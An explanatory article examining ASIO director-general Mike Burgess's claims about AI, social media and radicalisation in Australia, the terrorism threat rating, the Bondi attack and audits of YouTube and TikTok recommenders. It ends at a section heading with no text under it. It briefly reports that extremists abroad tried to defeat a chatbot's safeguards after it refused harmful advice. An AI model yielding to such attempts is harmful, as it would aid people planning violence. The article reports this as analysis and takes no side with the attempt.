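# Mike Burgess on AI, online radicalisation and violent extremism in Australia

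## What has Mike Burgess said about AI and extremism?

Mike Burgess heads the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), Australia's domestic security service. Since 2024 he has argued publicly that the internet breeds violent extremism, that social media speeds it up, and that artificial intelligence is likely to make radicalisation easier and faster. His remarks on AI are short and mostly about the future.

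The Australian government set up ASIO in 1949, when its main concern was Soviet espionage. The service collects intelligence on seven kinds of threat listed in its governing Act, including espionage, foreign interference, sabotage and politically motivated violence. It can intercept a suspect's communications with a warrant from the Attorney-General, and an independent Inspector-General checks that it acts lawfully. It cannot arrest or charge anyone; the police do that. Burgess, an engineer by background, has led ASIO since September 2019. The Lowy Institute's *ASIO Director-General of Security, Mike Burgess, to deliver 2025 Lowy Lecture* (2025) traces his career from the country's signals intelligence agency, which he joined in 1995 and later ran, through several cyber security posts, including one at the telecommunications company Telstra.

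Much of what the public knows about Mike Burgess's views comes from the Annual Threat Assessment, a speech he began giving in 2020. Before then, ASIO's directors-general rarely spoke outside closed briefings, according to The Strategist's *Many, varied audiences for ASIO's Annual Threat Assessment* (2026).

Burgess uses four terms that need defining. Radicalisation is the process by which a person comes to support or use violence for a cause. Violent extremism is that support or use of violence. ASIO divides it into religiously motivated and ideologically motivated kinds, and the ideological kind includes nationalist and racist extremism. Politically motivated violence is any violent act or threat meant or likely to achieve a political objective, so vandalising a politician's office could count. Terrorism is a narrower category of politically motivated violence that seeks to advance a political,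 religious or ideological cause through intimidation.

Burgess uses "AI" for two technologies, generative AI and recommender algorithms. Generative AI, such as chatbots, produces text, images or video. Recommender algorithms pick what a social media user sees next, and they were shaping what people saw online long before the public had chatbots.

### The speeches of 2024

The published text of Burgess's 28 February address, *ASIO Annual Threat Assessment 2024*, does not mention AI (Burgess, 2024). Burgess ranked espionage and foreign interference above terrorism as Australia's principal security concern. The terrorism threat level was "possible", and he said an equivalent rating for espionage would be "certain", the highest level on the scale. He did discuss extremists, including people who combine pieces of different ideologies into their own belief system, and he worried about individuals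 acting alone. He mentioned online technology mostly as a tool for spies, who were approaching Australians on professional networking sites under false names.

Eight weeks later, on 24 April, Burgess (2024) gave his fullest early statement on the subject, telling the National Press Club that AI was "HOT", meaning equal parts hype, opportunity and threat. He criticised the hype, saying a lot of what marketers called AI wasn't AI. He also said ASIO expected AI to bring a "step change" in what Australia's adversaries could do.

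Only two of Burgess's remarks that day tied AI to extremism. He said ASIO knew of extremists outside Australia who had asked a commercially available AI program for harmful advice and tried to get around its safeguards when it refused. He did not name the program, say how many people were involved, or say whether they got anything useful. He also said that "AI is likely to make radicalisation easier and faster", but did not explain how or give an example. The rest of his AI predictions were about foreign intelligence services, which he expected to spy on a larger scale, tailor their approaches to individual targets and spread more convincing disinformation. He described only two extremist investigations in any detail, one of a nationalist and racist network and one of a man in touch with Islamic State supporters overseas. He used both to illustrate the problem of encrypted messaging, and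 neither involved AI in his account.

In the Press Club speech, Burgess also called the internet the world's "most potent incubator of extremism", which became the first half of his best-known line. He added the second half on 11 October 2024 at the Social Media Summit in Adelaide, a meeting about harm to children online, two months after ASIO had raised the terrorism threat level to "probable". The Premier of South Australia's *Social Media Summit program revealed* had announced him as the keynote speaker. According to the South Australian Government's *The social dilemma*, Burgess called social media "a gold mine and a cesspit", repeated the line about the internet, and added that social media was the most potent accelerator of the extremism the internet incubates.

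An incubator is where extremist belief forms, whereas an accelerator spreads existing belief further or moves a person along more quickly. Burgess did offer a mechanism for acceleration. He said social media lets extremist ideologies and conspiracy theories travel at unprecedented scale and speed, and recommender algorithms push users towards harsher material. His example was "incel" content, made by and for men who blame women for their own lack of sexual partners. He cited research in which a popular app's algorithm recommended increasingly violent and misogynistic posts after ten minutes of viewing such content. He also said that not everyone who views it will be radicalised. His superlatives are harder to assess because he presented them as what he sees at ASIO, and a security service mostly sees people who raise concern, who are far outnumbered by those who see the material and move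 on.

It is less clear what AI adds to this chain. The government's news summary of the Adelaide speech, which is not a transcript, reports no remark about AI. The Lowy Institute's *2025 Lowy Lecture* (2025), an outline of an address Burgess gave thirteen months later, has a version with three links: the internet incubates grievance, social media accelerates extremism, and AI exacerbates disinformation. False information may well help to radicalise people, but claiming that AI worsens disinformation is not the same as claiming that it produces more extremists.

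### From forecast to near silence, 2025 and 2026

*ASIO Annual Threat Assessment 2025*, delivered on 19 February 2025, was the first Assessment that Burgess devoted to the future. In it, Burgess (2025) made public parts of a classified outlook to 2030 by ASIO's Futures Team, which uses secret intelligence, open sources and expert advice. He compared the team's work to studying the climate, in that it charts long-term shifts and does not predict particular storms.

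One of those shifts concerned young people. Burgess said that by 2030, people who had spent all their formative years online would be reaching an age at which they were vulnerable to radicalisation. If technology stayed on its current course, he said, extremist material would become easier to find, and "AI-fuelled algorithms" would make it easier for that material to reach adolescents looking for meaning and connection. This explained how AI might speed up radicalisation, which he had not done at the Press Club. His example in April 2024 had been a chatbot that extremists went to with questions. He was now worried about recommendation algorithms that bring extremist material to teenagers who may not have asked for it.

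In the same speech he said that radicalisation now "can take days and weeks rather than months and years". He described this as already happening and did not attribute it to AI. When he listed the forces behind the new terrorism that ASIO could not handle alone, he named social media, mental health, misinformation and conspiracy theories, encryption, and growing grievance. He also said that advances in technology were accelerating almost every trend he described. Those advances could include AI, but he did not say how much it contributed.

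On 4 November 2025 Burgess delivered the Lowy Lecture, the annual address of a Sydney foreign policy think tank. He spoke about social cohesion and sorted those who threaten it into three groups. The "aggrieved" are angry individuals drawn to conspiracy theories and hostile to authority. Many of them hold no openly violent views but may still see violence as a legitimate way to bring about change. The "opportunistic" are extremist organisations that exploit such people. Grattan (2025) reported in *ASIO boss warns of 'realistic possibility' foreign government could attempt to kill* that his example was a neo-Nazi group that used rallies about immigration and the cost of living to raise its profile. The "cunning" are hostile states, which he found the most concerning of the three. He said ASIO suspected one of them of forging propaganda in the name of a terrorist group.

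The internet, social media and AI were a small part of Burgess's lecture, taking up 52 seconds of about 29 minutes in the institute's outline. Needham (2025) reported for Reuters, in *Australian spy chief says 'state sanctioned trolls' sowing social discord*, that Burgess said algorithms accelerate extremism and raise the risk of violence, but that people create the content and decide to act on it. He feared real-world "aggro-rhythms", in which grievance and hostile rhetoric feed on themselves.

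Six weeks later, two gunmen attacked a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney and killed 15 people. In his first statement to a Senate committee in 2026, published as ASIO's *Senate Estimates opening statement February 2026* (2026), Burgess recalled his earlier warning that more Australians were being radicalised, and more quickly. He did not mention AI. He explained how the alleged attackers had escaped notice by saying they had shown a high level of security awareness and gone "dark".

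The Assessment of 24 June 2026 followed the same pattern. *The changing Australian threat landscape* (Gunaratna, 2026), an opinion article, reprints the speech in full, and the reprint's phrase "concurrent, cascading and compounding threats" matches the wording in the Reuters report *Australia's security environment degrading, spy chief warns* (Jose, 2026). Burgess directly blamed social media for amplifying grievance, eroding trust in institutions and creating "a permissive environment for violence". He described how terrorism has changed since the height of al-Qaeda and Islamic State: strangers online now often radicalise people, the process increasingly takes weeks, and extremists meet in encrypted chat rooms. He did not include AI among these changes and named it only once in the address, among the new tools that ASIO itself is "aggressively adopting".

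Burgess did not say in the speech that AI had sped up radicalisation, although it was an obvious occasion to do so and he had called this effect likely more than two years earlier. The omission does not show that ASIO has stopped worrying about AI, or that it has looked for an effect and found none. The speech had to cover Iranian arson plots, sabotage and spying on submarines, and a royal commission and a court case limited what he could say about Bondi.

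On 21 October 2026 Sandra Booth, an acting deputy commissioner of the Australian Federal Police, told a parliamentary inquiry that radicalising or manipulating someone online used to take months or years and now takes days in some cases. Xinhua's *AI driving acceleration of online radicalization* (2026) quotes her attributing the change to AI, along with growing grievance, young people's search for purpose, and the sophistication of online networks. Her claim goes further than Burgess did in any of these speeches, because she describes AI as already having an effect. But this is the police's claim, and it covers criminal manipulation as well as extremism.

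### What ASIO has seen and what it expects

Put side by side, Burgess's statements about AI differ a good deal in how much they commit him to.

| Statement about AI | Date | Standing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extremists abroad have sought harmful advice from a chatbot and tried to defeat its safeguards | April 2024 | Observed |
| AI will make radicalisation easier and faster | April 2024 | Assessed as likely |
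| AI will allow a step change in what adversaries can do | April 2024 | Forecast |
| AI will enable disinformation and deepfakes that erode trust in institutions | February 2025 | Forecast |
| AI-fuelled algorithms will help extremist material find vulnerable adolescents | February 2025 | Forecast, if technology stays on its current course |
| AI exacerbates disinformation | November 2025 | Present tense in the Lowy Institute's outline, with no case attached |

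The one firm observation about extremists and AI concerns people who already held extremist views and wanted practical help. It is evidence of misuse, but it provides little evidence about how people become radicalised. On AI's role in radicalisation, Burgess has offered only judgements of likelihood and forecasts, whereas he presents his claims about social media as a description of ASIO's current cases.

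A security service's forecasts can still deserve attention. In February 2025 Burgess listed earlier predictions that he said ASIO had got right, including the growth of nationalist and racist extremism and the radicalisation of young Australians. He chose the list himself, and none of the predictions on it was about AI. He also conceded that ASIO's forecasts are not always right.

### Objections to the speeches

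Some of Burgess's critics think he should say less. Pearls and Irritations' *ASIO's Mike Burgess and a lust for the limelight* (2025) accuses him of chasing headlines with "lurid half stories". Its main example is his Lowy Lecture warning that a foreign government might try to assassinate a dissident in Australia, a risk it treats as too small to deserve such prominence.

Sutton (2025), in *From spy chief to sociologist*, welcomes the annual speeches because intelligence agencies otherwise escape the scrutiny that other parts of government face, but he objects that Burgess has strayed into social commentary. Sutton counts 18 uses of the word "cohesion" in the Lowy Lecture, four in the February 2025 Assessment and none in the 2024 one, and says Burgess never defined it. Burgess said that cohesion was eroding and trust in institutions declining. Sutton responds with a long-running survey by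 the Scanlon Foundation Research Institute, in which most measures of cohesion were reasonably stable over the previous one to two years and trust in government rose from 2024 to 2025.

Defenders of the speeches say their purpose is to warn the public. Corera, Bassi and Taylor (2025) note in *ASIO's step-up in warning frequency means we are less secure* that the ASIO Act expressly allows the director-general to communicate intelligence, and argue that he aims to build resilience, not to alarm people. Burgess gave a similar reason in June 2026, when he said he was frank in order to guard against complacency. He went on to ask Australians for more tolerance and mutual respect, which he admitted was "not traditional territory for a spy chief".

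That is a good answer to the charge of scaremongering, but it doesn't answer Sutton's point, because having a right to warn the public doesn't make a given warning accurate. A national survey records what most people think, so its results could hold steady while a small number of people moved towards violence. But Burgess made his claim about the country as a whole, and the surveys are better evidence on that question.

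The same difficulty applies to what Burgess says about AI. Whether chatbots and recommenders are changing how people radicalise is only partly a matter for secret intelligence, because much of the relevant behaviour happens on platforms that outsiders can study. Scott's *Right sizing terror threat* made the general argument after the threat level rose in August 2024. Scott credited Burgess with bringing security further into public debate than any other Australian intelligence leader, but doubted that a service that works in secret was better placed to judge social trends than researchers who work in the open. He preferred to give that work to a new open-source intelligence agency.

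## Why was the terrorism threat level raised to "probable", and what has happened since?

The National Terrorism Threat Level is ASIO's public rating of how likely terrorism is in Australia. It has five levels: not expected, possible, probable, expected and certain. ASIO's National Threat Assessment Centre does the analysis for the rating, and ASIO consults federal and state police before and after changing it.

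Australia raised its terrorism threat level in September 2014, for the first time in more than a decade, as Islamic State urged its supporters to attack in their home countries. The levels had different names then, and the Counter Extremism Project's *Australia* records a move from "medium" to "high". Later accounts use today's terms. Pal (2024), in *Australia raises terror threat level to 'probable' from 'possible'*, counts eight years at "probable" before ASIO lowered the level to "possible" in November 2022. By then, Islamic State had lost its territory, and ASIO was investigating fewer extremists with both the intent and the ability to attack in Australia. Burgess said at the time that he could "almost guarantee" the level would have to go up again, and ASIO raised it back to "probable" on 5 August 2024.

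### Burgess's reasons

Burgess (2024) said in *National Terrorism Threat Level* that the level was raised because more Australians were radicalising, they were doing so faster and across a wider range of ideologies, and more of them were willing to use violence. Politically motivated violence was now a principal concern alongside espionage and foreign interference, which it had not been in his speech that February.

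His main evidence was a run of eight attacks or disruptions in four months, all of them alleged or possible terrorism. The oldest alleged perpetrator was 21 and the youngest 14. He would not discuss the cases in detail, but the period takes in the stabbing of a bishop at a church in Wakeley, western Sydney, by a 16-year-old. He drew four features from them:

- The likeliest attacker was an individual or small group with a knife, a gun or a home-made explosive.
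- People were moving to violence with little or no warning, and sometimes with hardly any planning.
- Minors were again taking up violent extremism.
- Motives had become more varied and more personal. Some of the alleged perpetrators appeared to hold extreme religious beliefs and others nationalist and racist ones.

Some of this had happened before. Zammit (2019), in *How did the Islamic State's rise reshape jihadist plots inside Australia?*, found that lone individuals or pairs were behind almost all the jihadist plots of 2014 to 2018, that knives were a common weapon, and that several plotters were under 18. A 15-year-old murdered a police employee in Sydney in 2015. Burgess himself spoke of a "resurgence" of minors, but he presented the speed and the mixture of motives as different from 2014. Victoria University's *ASIO has now declared the terrorist threat to Australia is 'probable'*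 (2024) points out, however, that political ideology and personal grievance have always overlapped to some degree.

Burgess said that when ASIO raised the level, it had no intelligence of a current plot and did not expect an imminent attack. It did not believe that events in Gaza had directly inspired any of the plots it had investigated in the previous year, which is why it had not raised the level straight after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. But he thought the war had done indirect damage by feeding grievance and intolerance. He declined to say which ideology the next attacker was likely to hold.

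Burgess treated technology as a secondary factor. He called the internet and social media "the primary platforms for radicalisation" and said every one of ASIO's investigative subjects used encryption. Neither he nor the notice that ASIO sent to partner organisations that week mentioned AI. The notice, which the National Native Title Tribunal's *ASIO update* (2024) reproduces, describes social media as a "key driver of volatility". ASIO evidently thought it could explain the higher rating without citing AI, less than four months after Burgess had said that AI would probably make radicalisation easier and faster.

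### How high a bar is "probable"?

Burgess defined "probable" as a greater than 50% chance of an attack in Australia, or of attack planning, within twelve months. The inclusion of attack planning matters because ASIO and the police uncover it far more often than anyone carries out an attack.

In a simple model where plots arrive independently at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − e^(−r). That chance passes 50% once *r* reaches 0.69, or about one plot every 17 months. In his August 2024 statement, Burgess said that ASIO and the police had disrupted 24 attacks since 2014. That is roughly 2.4 a year, which in this model gives a 91% chance of at least one in a given year.

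But the plots came in clusters. The justice minister counted 13 foiled attacks by the end of July 2017, according to HuffPost Australia's *A Brief History Of Terror Raids In Australia* (2017), so more than half of the 24 fell in the first three years. Police and intelligence agencies stopped five plots in 2016 alone, The Strategist's *The Counterterrorism Yearbook 2017* (2017) reports. Arrests had slowed by 2018, when eight people were charged with terrorism offences, the fewest since 2014, according to The Strategist's *Counterterrorism yearbook 2019*. Plots have since become more frequent again. ASIO disrupted five in 2024, and the total had reached 33 by September 2026, according to Greene's *ASIO reveals 16 disrupted terror threats since Bondi shootings* (2026).

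| Period | What the source counts | Number | Average per year | Chance of at least one in a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2000 to 2013 | Jihadist plots (Zammit) | 4 | 0.3 | 25% |
| September 2014 to July 2017 | Foiled attacks (HuffPost Australia) | 13 | 4.5 | 99% |
| August 2017 to August 2024 | Remainder of Burgess's 24 | 11 | 1.6 | 79% |
| August 2024 to September 2026 | Remainder of the 33 (Greene) | 9 | 4.3 | 99% |

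These figures are rough. Ministers and ASIO may not have counted plots in the same way over the twelve years, and Zammit's count of four excludes other ideologies. The totals also omit successful attacks and undetected planning, and including them would raise the percentages. But if one event overseas sets off several plots at once, some years will have many plots and others none, so the chance of at least one is lower than a calculation from the average would give.

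Still, Australia has been finding plots since 2014 at a rate well above the 50% threshold. The threshold has some meaning, since the jihadist plots of 2000 to 2013 were too infrequent to meet it. But when plots turn up more than once a year, "probable" applies equally to a bad year and a very bad one, and a single foiled plot in a year with no attack would be enough to bear the rating out.

This arithmetic doesn't show whether ASIO was right to raise the level in August 2024. The average rate over the whole period implies a 79% chance, yet the level was "possible" for about the last 20 months of it. Either plots were much rarer in those months than in the years before, or ASIO was judging by something other than a count of past disruptions. Burgess's account suggests the second explanation is at least partly right, because he refers to the number of extremists with intent and capability and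 to a public mood more permissive of violence.

Deadly attacks are much less common than plots. The Victoria University article cites a database that records 18 fatal terrorist incidents in Australia from 1970 to 2020, with 27 deaths. That is about one fatal incident every three years, or roughly a 30% chance in any one year. On the long-run record, a deadly attack in a given year was therefore less likely than not, although the word "probable" may bring one to mind.

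### The Bondi Beach attack

Two gunmen fired on a crowd of about 1,000 at a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach on 14 December 2025, killing 15 people and injuring 40. The dead ranged from a 10-year-old girl to an 87-year-old Holocaust survivor, according to the Special Envoy to Combat Antisemitism's *Combatting Antisemitism* (2026), which calls the shooting Australia's worst terrorist attack. Police killed one gunman and arrested the other less than eight minutes after the shooting began.

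The Australian Federal Police (AFP) allege that the attackers were a father and son who acted alone and were inspired by Islamic State. The AFP's *Opening statement* (2026) to a Senate committee lists 59 charges against the son, including 15 of murder and one of committing a terrorist act. SBS News' *The antisemitism royal commission hearings are over. What happens now?* (2026) reported that the son, Naveed Akram, had not entered a plea by late August 2026.

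The case matches only part of what Burgess had warned about. He had warned of small groups as well as individuals, and of guns. But the accused and his late father were both adults, and the alleged motive was allegiance to a well-known terrorist organisation, not a mix of personal grievances. ASIO had also come across them before, and Burgess told the Senate in February 2026 that he stood by a 2019 assessment that the Akrams neither adhered to violent extremism nor intended to engage in it at that time.

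Burgess has also described Bondi as a case of extremists moving to violence with little or no warning. That is true from ASIO's side: counsel assisting the royal commission into the attack has said there is no evidence that any agency had specific information about it. But in August 2024 Burgess was describing violence that was "almost spontaneous", whereas he says the alleged Bondi attackers hid a plot, which implies preparation. How the two men came to their alleged beliefs, how long it took and what part the internet played are matters for the trial, and much of the official evidence is secret. Until more is known, Bondi is not good evidence for or against his account of online radicalisation.

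In August 2024 Burgess did not single out Jewish Australians as at risk. He told the commission that ASIO was already worried about antisemitism but had not assessed them as the most likely targets at that time. Arson attacks on Jewish premises began that October, and ASIO later traced at least two of them to Iran. By 2025 ASIO considered antisemitism one of its most pressing priorities.

The national rating had some effect on policing but did not determine how many officers stood guard at Bondi. Australian Jewish News' *ASIO identified antisemitism "one of its most pressing priorities"* reported evidence that New South Wales Police updated its assessment of crowded places after the rise to "probable". The force did not prepare a threat assessment for the Bondi event because it reserved those for five major occasions in the calendar. A Jewish community security group had warned police in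 November that an attack on the community was "likely" and had named the beach celebration as a concern. It asked for officers to stay throughout, but police chose to send occasional patrols, and four officers were there when the shooting started.

### The limits of the scale

Two cases in Western Australia followed within weeks. On 26 January 2026 a 31-year-old man allegedly threw a home-made bomb into a rally in support of First Nations people. The AFP charged him with an act of terrorism and say he acted for a nationalist and racist cause. In February police charged a second man with planning a mass-casualty attack on the state parliament, police headquarters and mosques. Burgess said ASIO's covert online team played a key role in finding him.

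In June 2026, Burgess cited these cases in response to calls for ASIO to concentrate on Sunni extremism after Bondi. He said it was too simplistic to assume a single terrorism threat. The cases show that the threats vary, but one threat can still be larger than the rest. In September he confirmed that Sunni violent extremism still made up most of ASIO's counter-terrorism caseload, Greene reported.

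The count of major plots foiled since 2014 rose from 28 in February to 31 by June. Burgess calls a plot "major" only if an attack is imminent or planning is advanced, so the count leaves out many interventions made at an earlier stage. Between the Bondi attack and September 2026, ASIO and police dealt with another 16 cases that they considered serious but not necessarily imminent.

Burgess told the royal commission in May that the threat was at the upper end of "probable". In the June speech, which Gunaratna reprints, he said "PROBABLE does not tell the full story". He thought political violence was becoming more likely than the rating implied, but ASIO could not raise it to "expected" because that requires intelligence about a specific attack, and ASIO had none.

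This is a flaw in the scale's design. A reader would take "expected" to mean more likely than "probable", but ASIO can use it only when it knows of a particular plan. If the main danger is someone who gives no warning, the risk can keep rising while the rating stays the same. On the rough figures above, the chance of at least one plot in a year rose from 79% to 99%, and "probable" covers both.

### Did ASIO neglect counter-terrorism?

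The government set up the Royal Commission on Antisemitism and Social Cohesion in January 2026, led by former High Court judge Virginia Bell. Her interim report of 30 April started a dispute over funding. Funding for Australia's intelligence agencies had grown by 31% between 2020 and 2025, and ASIO's budget by 37%, but the share going to counter-terrorism had "significantly declined" across the agencies as a whole, according to SBS News' *Counterterrorism funds 'significantly declined' ahead of Bondi attack*. The opposition Liberal Party accused the government of making counter-terrorism a lower priority while the threat was growing. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese replied that funding had gone up.

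Both can be right. The total rose 31%, so spending on counter-terrorism would have fallen in dollar terms, before allowing for inflation, only if its share had dropped by about a quarter or more. The size of the drop in share is classified, and the published finding doesn't show how much of it happened at ASIO, whose budget rose from about $560 million to $770 million.

Burgess agreed that ASIO "pivoted" towards foreign interference in 2022, but denied that this had harmed counter-terrorism, saying the terrorism workload was already shrinking. He said ASIO had put more resources into counter-terrorism when it raised the threat level in 2024 and kept doing so in the months before Bondi. "Resourcing followed the threat," he said in June. He added that almost twice as many officers worked on counter-terrorism in 2025 as in 2005.

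The comparison with 2005 gives Burgess's case little support, because the dispute is about what happened after 2020. His claim about 2024 is more relevant, but the public cannot check it. He also told the commission that ASIO chose not to ask for more resources in 2024 and 2025. Budget rules would have required it to offer savings elsewhere, and new recruits would have taken about a year to arrive. In retrospect, he did not think ASIO had needed more money, and he said it had addressed every serious matter it knew of.

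That last assurance covers only threats ASIO had recognised. After raising the level in August 2024, ASIO rechecked people it had judged in the previous 12 months to hold a violent ideology but to be unlikely to act on it. That review would not have covered the 2019 assessment of the Akrams, which was too old and had found no violent extremism. It is unknown whether a wider review would have found anything.

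J-Wire's *Royal commission rejects bid to keep documents secret* reports that Bell has said she needs to compare the priority and resources agencies gave to counter-terrorism before and after August 2024. The government tried to withhold some of the funding evidence, including parts of Burgess's statements, citing cabinet confidentiality. Bell overruled it, but AAP's *Anti-Semitism inquiry gets full counter-terrorism data* says the material will not be made public.

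The Royal Commission on Antisemitism and Social Cohesion's *Interim Report* (2026) did not decide whether there had been an intelligence failure. Albanese went further than its findings when he said it made clear that there was "no inadequacy" in the agencies' work to prevent terrorism. Bell did find that existing laws had not hindered the agencies, and that no urgent changes were needed to keep Australians safe. The report makes 14 recommendations, five of them confidential. One public recommendation is to review the joint counter-terrorism teams in which ASIO works with police, including how they share information.

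Bell's final report is due on 18 December 2026. SBS News' *Antisemitism royal commission to report later than planned* (2026) reported that she asked for four extra days so that it would not overshadow the first anniversary of the attack. The public version may be incomplete. LSJ's *Royal commission hands down interim report on Bondi terror attack* notes that she withheld a chapter of the interim report, on what the agencies did before the attack, until after the criminal trial.

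## Does AI make radicalisation faster, especially among the young?

Burgess's forecast about AI builds on his claims that Australian extremists are getting younger and that they radicalise faster than they used to. He has given some figures on age, but the claim about speed is harder to check. The case for AI as a cause depends a good deal on the kind of AI.

### Are extremists getting younger?

In February 2025 Burgess released some results from a review of ASIO's counter-terrorism cases since 2013. The median age at which minors first came under investigation was 15. About 85% of the minors were male and fewer than 17% were born overseas. Those born overseas had typically arrived at four or five. He also said almost all the potential terrorist matters ASIO investigated in 2024 involved minors.

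The median age of 15 is less informative than it seems, because ASIO calculated it only among minors, and few children under 12 come to a security service's attention. If the cases were spread evenly between the 12th and 18th birthdays, the median would still be 15. Burgess said the review's most obvious trend was that "the young are getting younger", but he gave no earlier median for comparison. He also didn't say how many minors ASIO had investigated, or what share of all its cases they made up. The birthplace figure is more useful, because it suggests that few of these teenagers brought their beliefs with them from another country.

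His statement about 2024 is more striking, but it covers a small number of matters, and a matter "involves" a minor even if the other suspects are adults. According to Kershaw, in *AFP Commissioner Reece Kershaw Budget Estimates Statement*, counter-terrorism police investigated 27 people aged 17 or under between July 2021 and mid-2024. The youngest was 12, and police charged more than 60% of them. By May 2026 police had charged 32 people with violent extremist material offences, and 19 of them were 17 or younger, according to Wong and Garbutt-Young, in *Online spaces, social media speeding up radicalisation*. That is a high proportion, but the offence dates only from January 2024, so there is no equivalent figure for the Islamic State years. The offence also concerns online material, and teenagers spend much of their time online.

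An agency that puts more officers on social networking sites will also find more teenage extremists, even if their number hasn't changed. Burgess calls the work of ASIO's covert online team increasingly critical. On one popular site, the team found a 12-year-old self-professed neo-Nazi in the United States who was talking about live-streaming a school shooting, and ASIO alerted its American counterpart.

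Better detection can't explain everything, though. A 16-year-old stabbing a bishop in front of a congregation comes to light whether or not anyone was monitoring him. Attacks and advanced plots are better evidence of a change than the size of ASIO's caseload, and the alleged perpetrators in the eight incidents of 2024 were strikingly young. But eight incidents in four months could be a chance cluster, and a 15-year-old had already killed someone in Sydney in 2015.

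### How would anyone time radicalisation?

Burgess says radicalisation can now take "days and weeks", compared with months or years when Islamic State was at its height. *Social insecurity*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (Coyne and Bassi 2026), also describes pathways to radicalisation as faster and more individualised.

Measuring how fast someone radicalises requires a start and an end, and neither is obvious. Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 2* on right-wing extremism quotes the Australian Institute of Criminology, which says people generally understand radicalisation as a gradual process with several drivers. The start could be the first time a person watches an extremist video, searches for one or expresses approval. The end could be support for violence, a step towards an attack, or an arrest. Suppose a teenager watches misogynistic videos for a year, joins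 a neo-Nazi chat group in March and threatens an attack in April. His radicalisation took either a few weeks or more than a year, depending on which start is chosen.

Burgess also said that the alleged plotters of 2024 moved towards violence more quickly than ASIO had seen before. This refers to the time between forming a belief and acting on it, which could shorten even if people took just as long to form the belief.

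Growth in the number of extremists can also make radicalisation seem to have sped up when it hasn't. Suppose that half of all people who radicalise take a month and half take two years, and that these proportions never change. If the same number start every year, half the cases that reach ASIO will be fast. If the number starting doubles each year, the fast cases will come from this year's intake and the slow ones from an intake about a quarter the size, so about 80% of cases will be fast. Burgess says that more Australians are radicalising, so this effect could account for part of what his officers see. Earlier intervention by police would also make radicalisation look faster, because the period being measured would end sooner.

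Burgess may still be right. His statement that radicalisation "can take days" is true if it has happened a few times, and investigators searching a suspect's phone may find good evidence of when an interest began. But showing that radicalisation has generally become faster would require comparing how long it took across all cases in both periods, using the same definition. ASIO has already gone back through its files to 2013 to work out people's ages, and it could do the same for how long they took to radicalise.

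### Recommender algorithms

Recommender algorithms have been part of this debate longer than any other form of AI. They log what a user watches, likes and skips, predict what will hold that person's attention, and offer more of it. Each new reaction refines the next prediction. ASIO told a parliamentary inquiry in October 2026 that this process traps users in an echo chamber and speeds up radicalisation, according to The Queenslander's *Scrutiny on social media for fanning political violence* (2026).

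Burgess said in Adelaide that algorithms give people who engage with extremist material more of it. Maddison reports in *Protect children from online hellholes, spy chief urges* that he also said studies suggest users can go from mainstream to extreme content "in just a few clicks". The evidence for the first claim is much better than for the second.

Early research on YouTube mostly used simulated users. *AutoLike* (2025) describes one such study, in which Ribeiro and colleagues started from known radical channels and followed keyword searches and recommendations. Such studies can show that a route to extremist videos exists, but not how many people take it.

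Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, studied real users instead. They surveyed 1,181 American adults and used a browser extension to record their browsing, including the videos they watched and the recommendations YouTube showed them, for a median of 133 days each between July and December 2020. They used experts' lists to identify "extremist" channels, such as white supremacist ones, and "alternative" channels, a milder group that includes men's rights activists.

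Only 6% of participants watched any video from an extremist channel, and 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent watching such videos. About 85% of views of extremist channels came from people who subscribed to at least one of them. Around half of visits to these videos came from outside YouTube, often through links on other sites.

The researchers then looked for "rabbit holes", in which YouTube leads people to something more extreme than they had chosen to follow. They applied four conditions, one after another:

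| Condition added | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| That channel was of a more extreme type than the one they were watching | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| They did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| They did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

For 1% of participants, such a sequence ended at an extremist channel, so "just a few clicks" does happen, but rarely. Burgess's other statement is better supported. When people were already watching a video from an extremist channel, 41% of the recommendations beside it led to another extremist channel.

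Those figures are now dated. YouTube changed its recommender in 2019, before the study began, and Chen and colleagues warn that people susceptible to the earlier version may already have been radicalised. They treat their count as a lower bound. They also studied adults using web browsers, not teenagers on phones, and the extremist channels in their study were mostly on the American far right.

A newer study, *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026), looked at TikTok, which has a younger audience. It used 68 automated accounts that posed as Americans aged 18 to 24. Most began by watching 25 videos on one side of a divisive topic: US politics, vaccination, climate change or the belief that the Earth is flat. They then scrolled the main feed for about an hour a day over 15 days. A language model picked out the videos that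 matched each account's supposed interests, and the account watched them in full and liked them. It did the same with cooking videos as a neutral comparison.

For accounts interested in US politics, political videos grew rapidly after the first day to between 60% and 80% of what TikTok showed. For accounts interested in the other topics, the share of videos on those topics fell, and cooking videos gradually replaced them. Over the whole period, the eight accounts in the politics group saw 5,117 videos on their topic, compared with 735 for the flat Earth group, 126 for the vaccine group and six for the climate change group. Accounts that had started on one side of politics mostly kept getting videos from that side, but the share of those videos did not grow over time.

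This is an echo chamber of the kind ASIO describes, at least for politics, and it formed within days. But the researchers measured only the feed, which can change in a day without the person changing. They did not test violent extremist content, which TikTok might suppress, as it seemed to do with misinformation, or might fail to catch. They also sorted videos by topic and political side, so they could have missed a shift towards harsher videos on the same side.

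Other audits have produced conflicting results. Pecher and colleagues cite one that found TikTok moved users towards far-right content they had not sought, and others that found platforms steered people to mainstream or entertaining videos. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that earlier findings were hard to reproduce and stayed valid only for a short time.

There is less evidence about minors. One study that Pecher and colleagues cite found no difference between youth and adult accounts in exposure to harmful content on TikTok, though the content could still affect the two groups differently. *AutoLike* summarises a survey in which 43% of 78 TikTok users at an Italian eating disorder centre for children and adolescents said the app had shown them unsolicited content promoting eating disorders as a lifestyle. The survey was small, concerned a different harm and relied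 on patients' memories, but it covered young people who were already vulnerable. Burgess worries about this group, and an average across all users would hide their experience.

Rare events also matter more to a security service than to most researchers. If recommendations lead one user in a hundred to an extremist channel, and a tiny fraction of those users turn to violence, the platform could add several cases a year to ASIO's workload while barely affecting the average user. The studies so far make it unlikely that recommenders routinely turn uninterested people into extremists, but they are consistent with recommenders showing much more extremist material to people who have already started looking for it.

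### Propaganda made with generative AI

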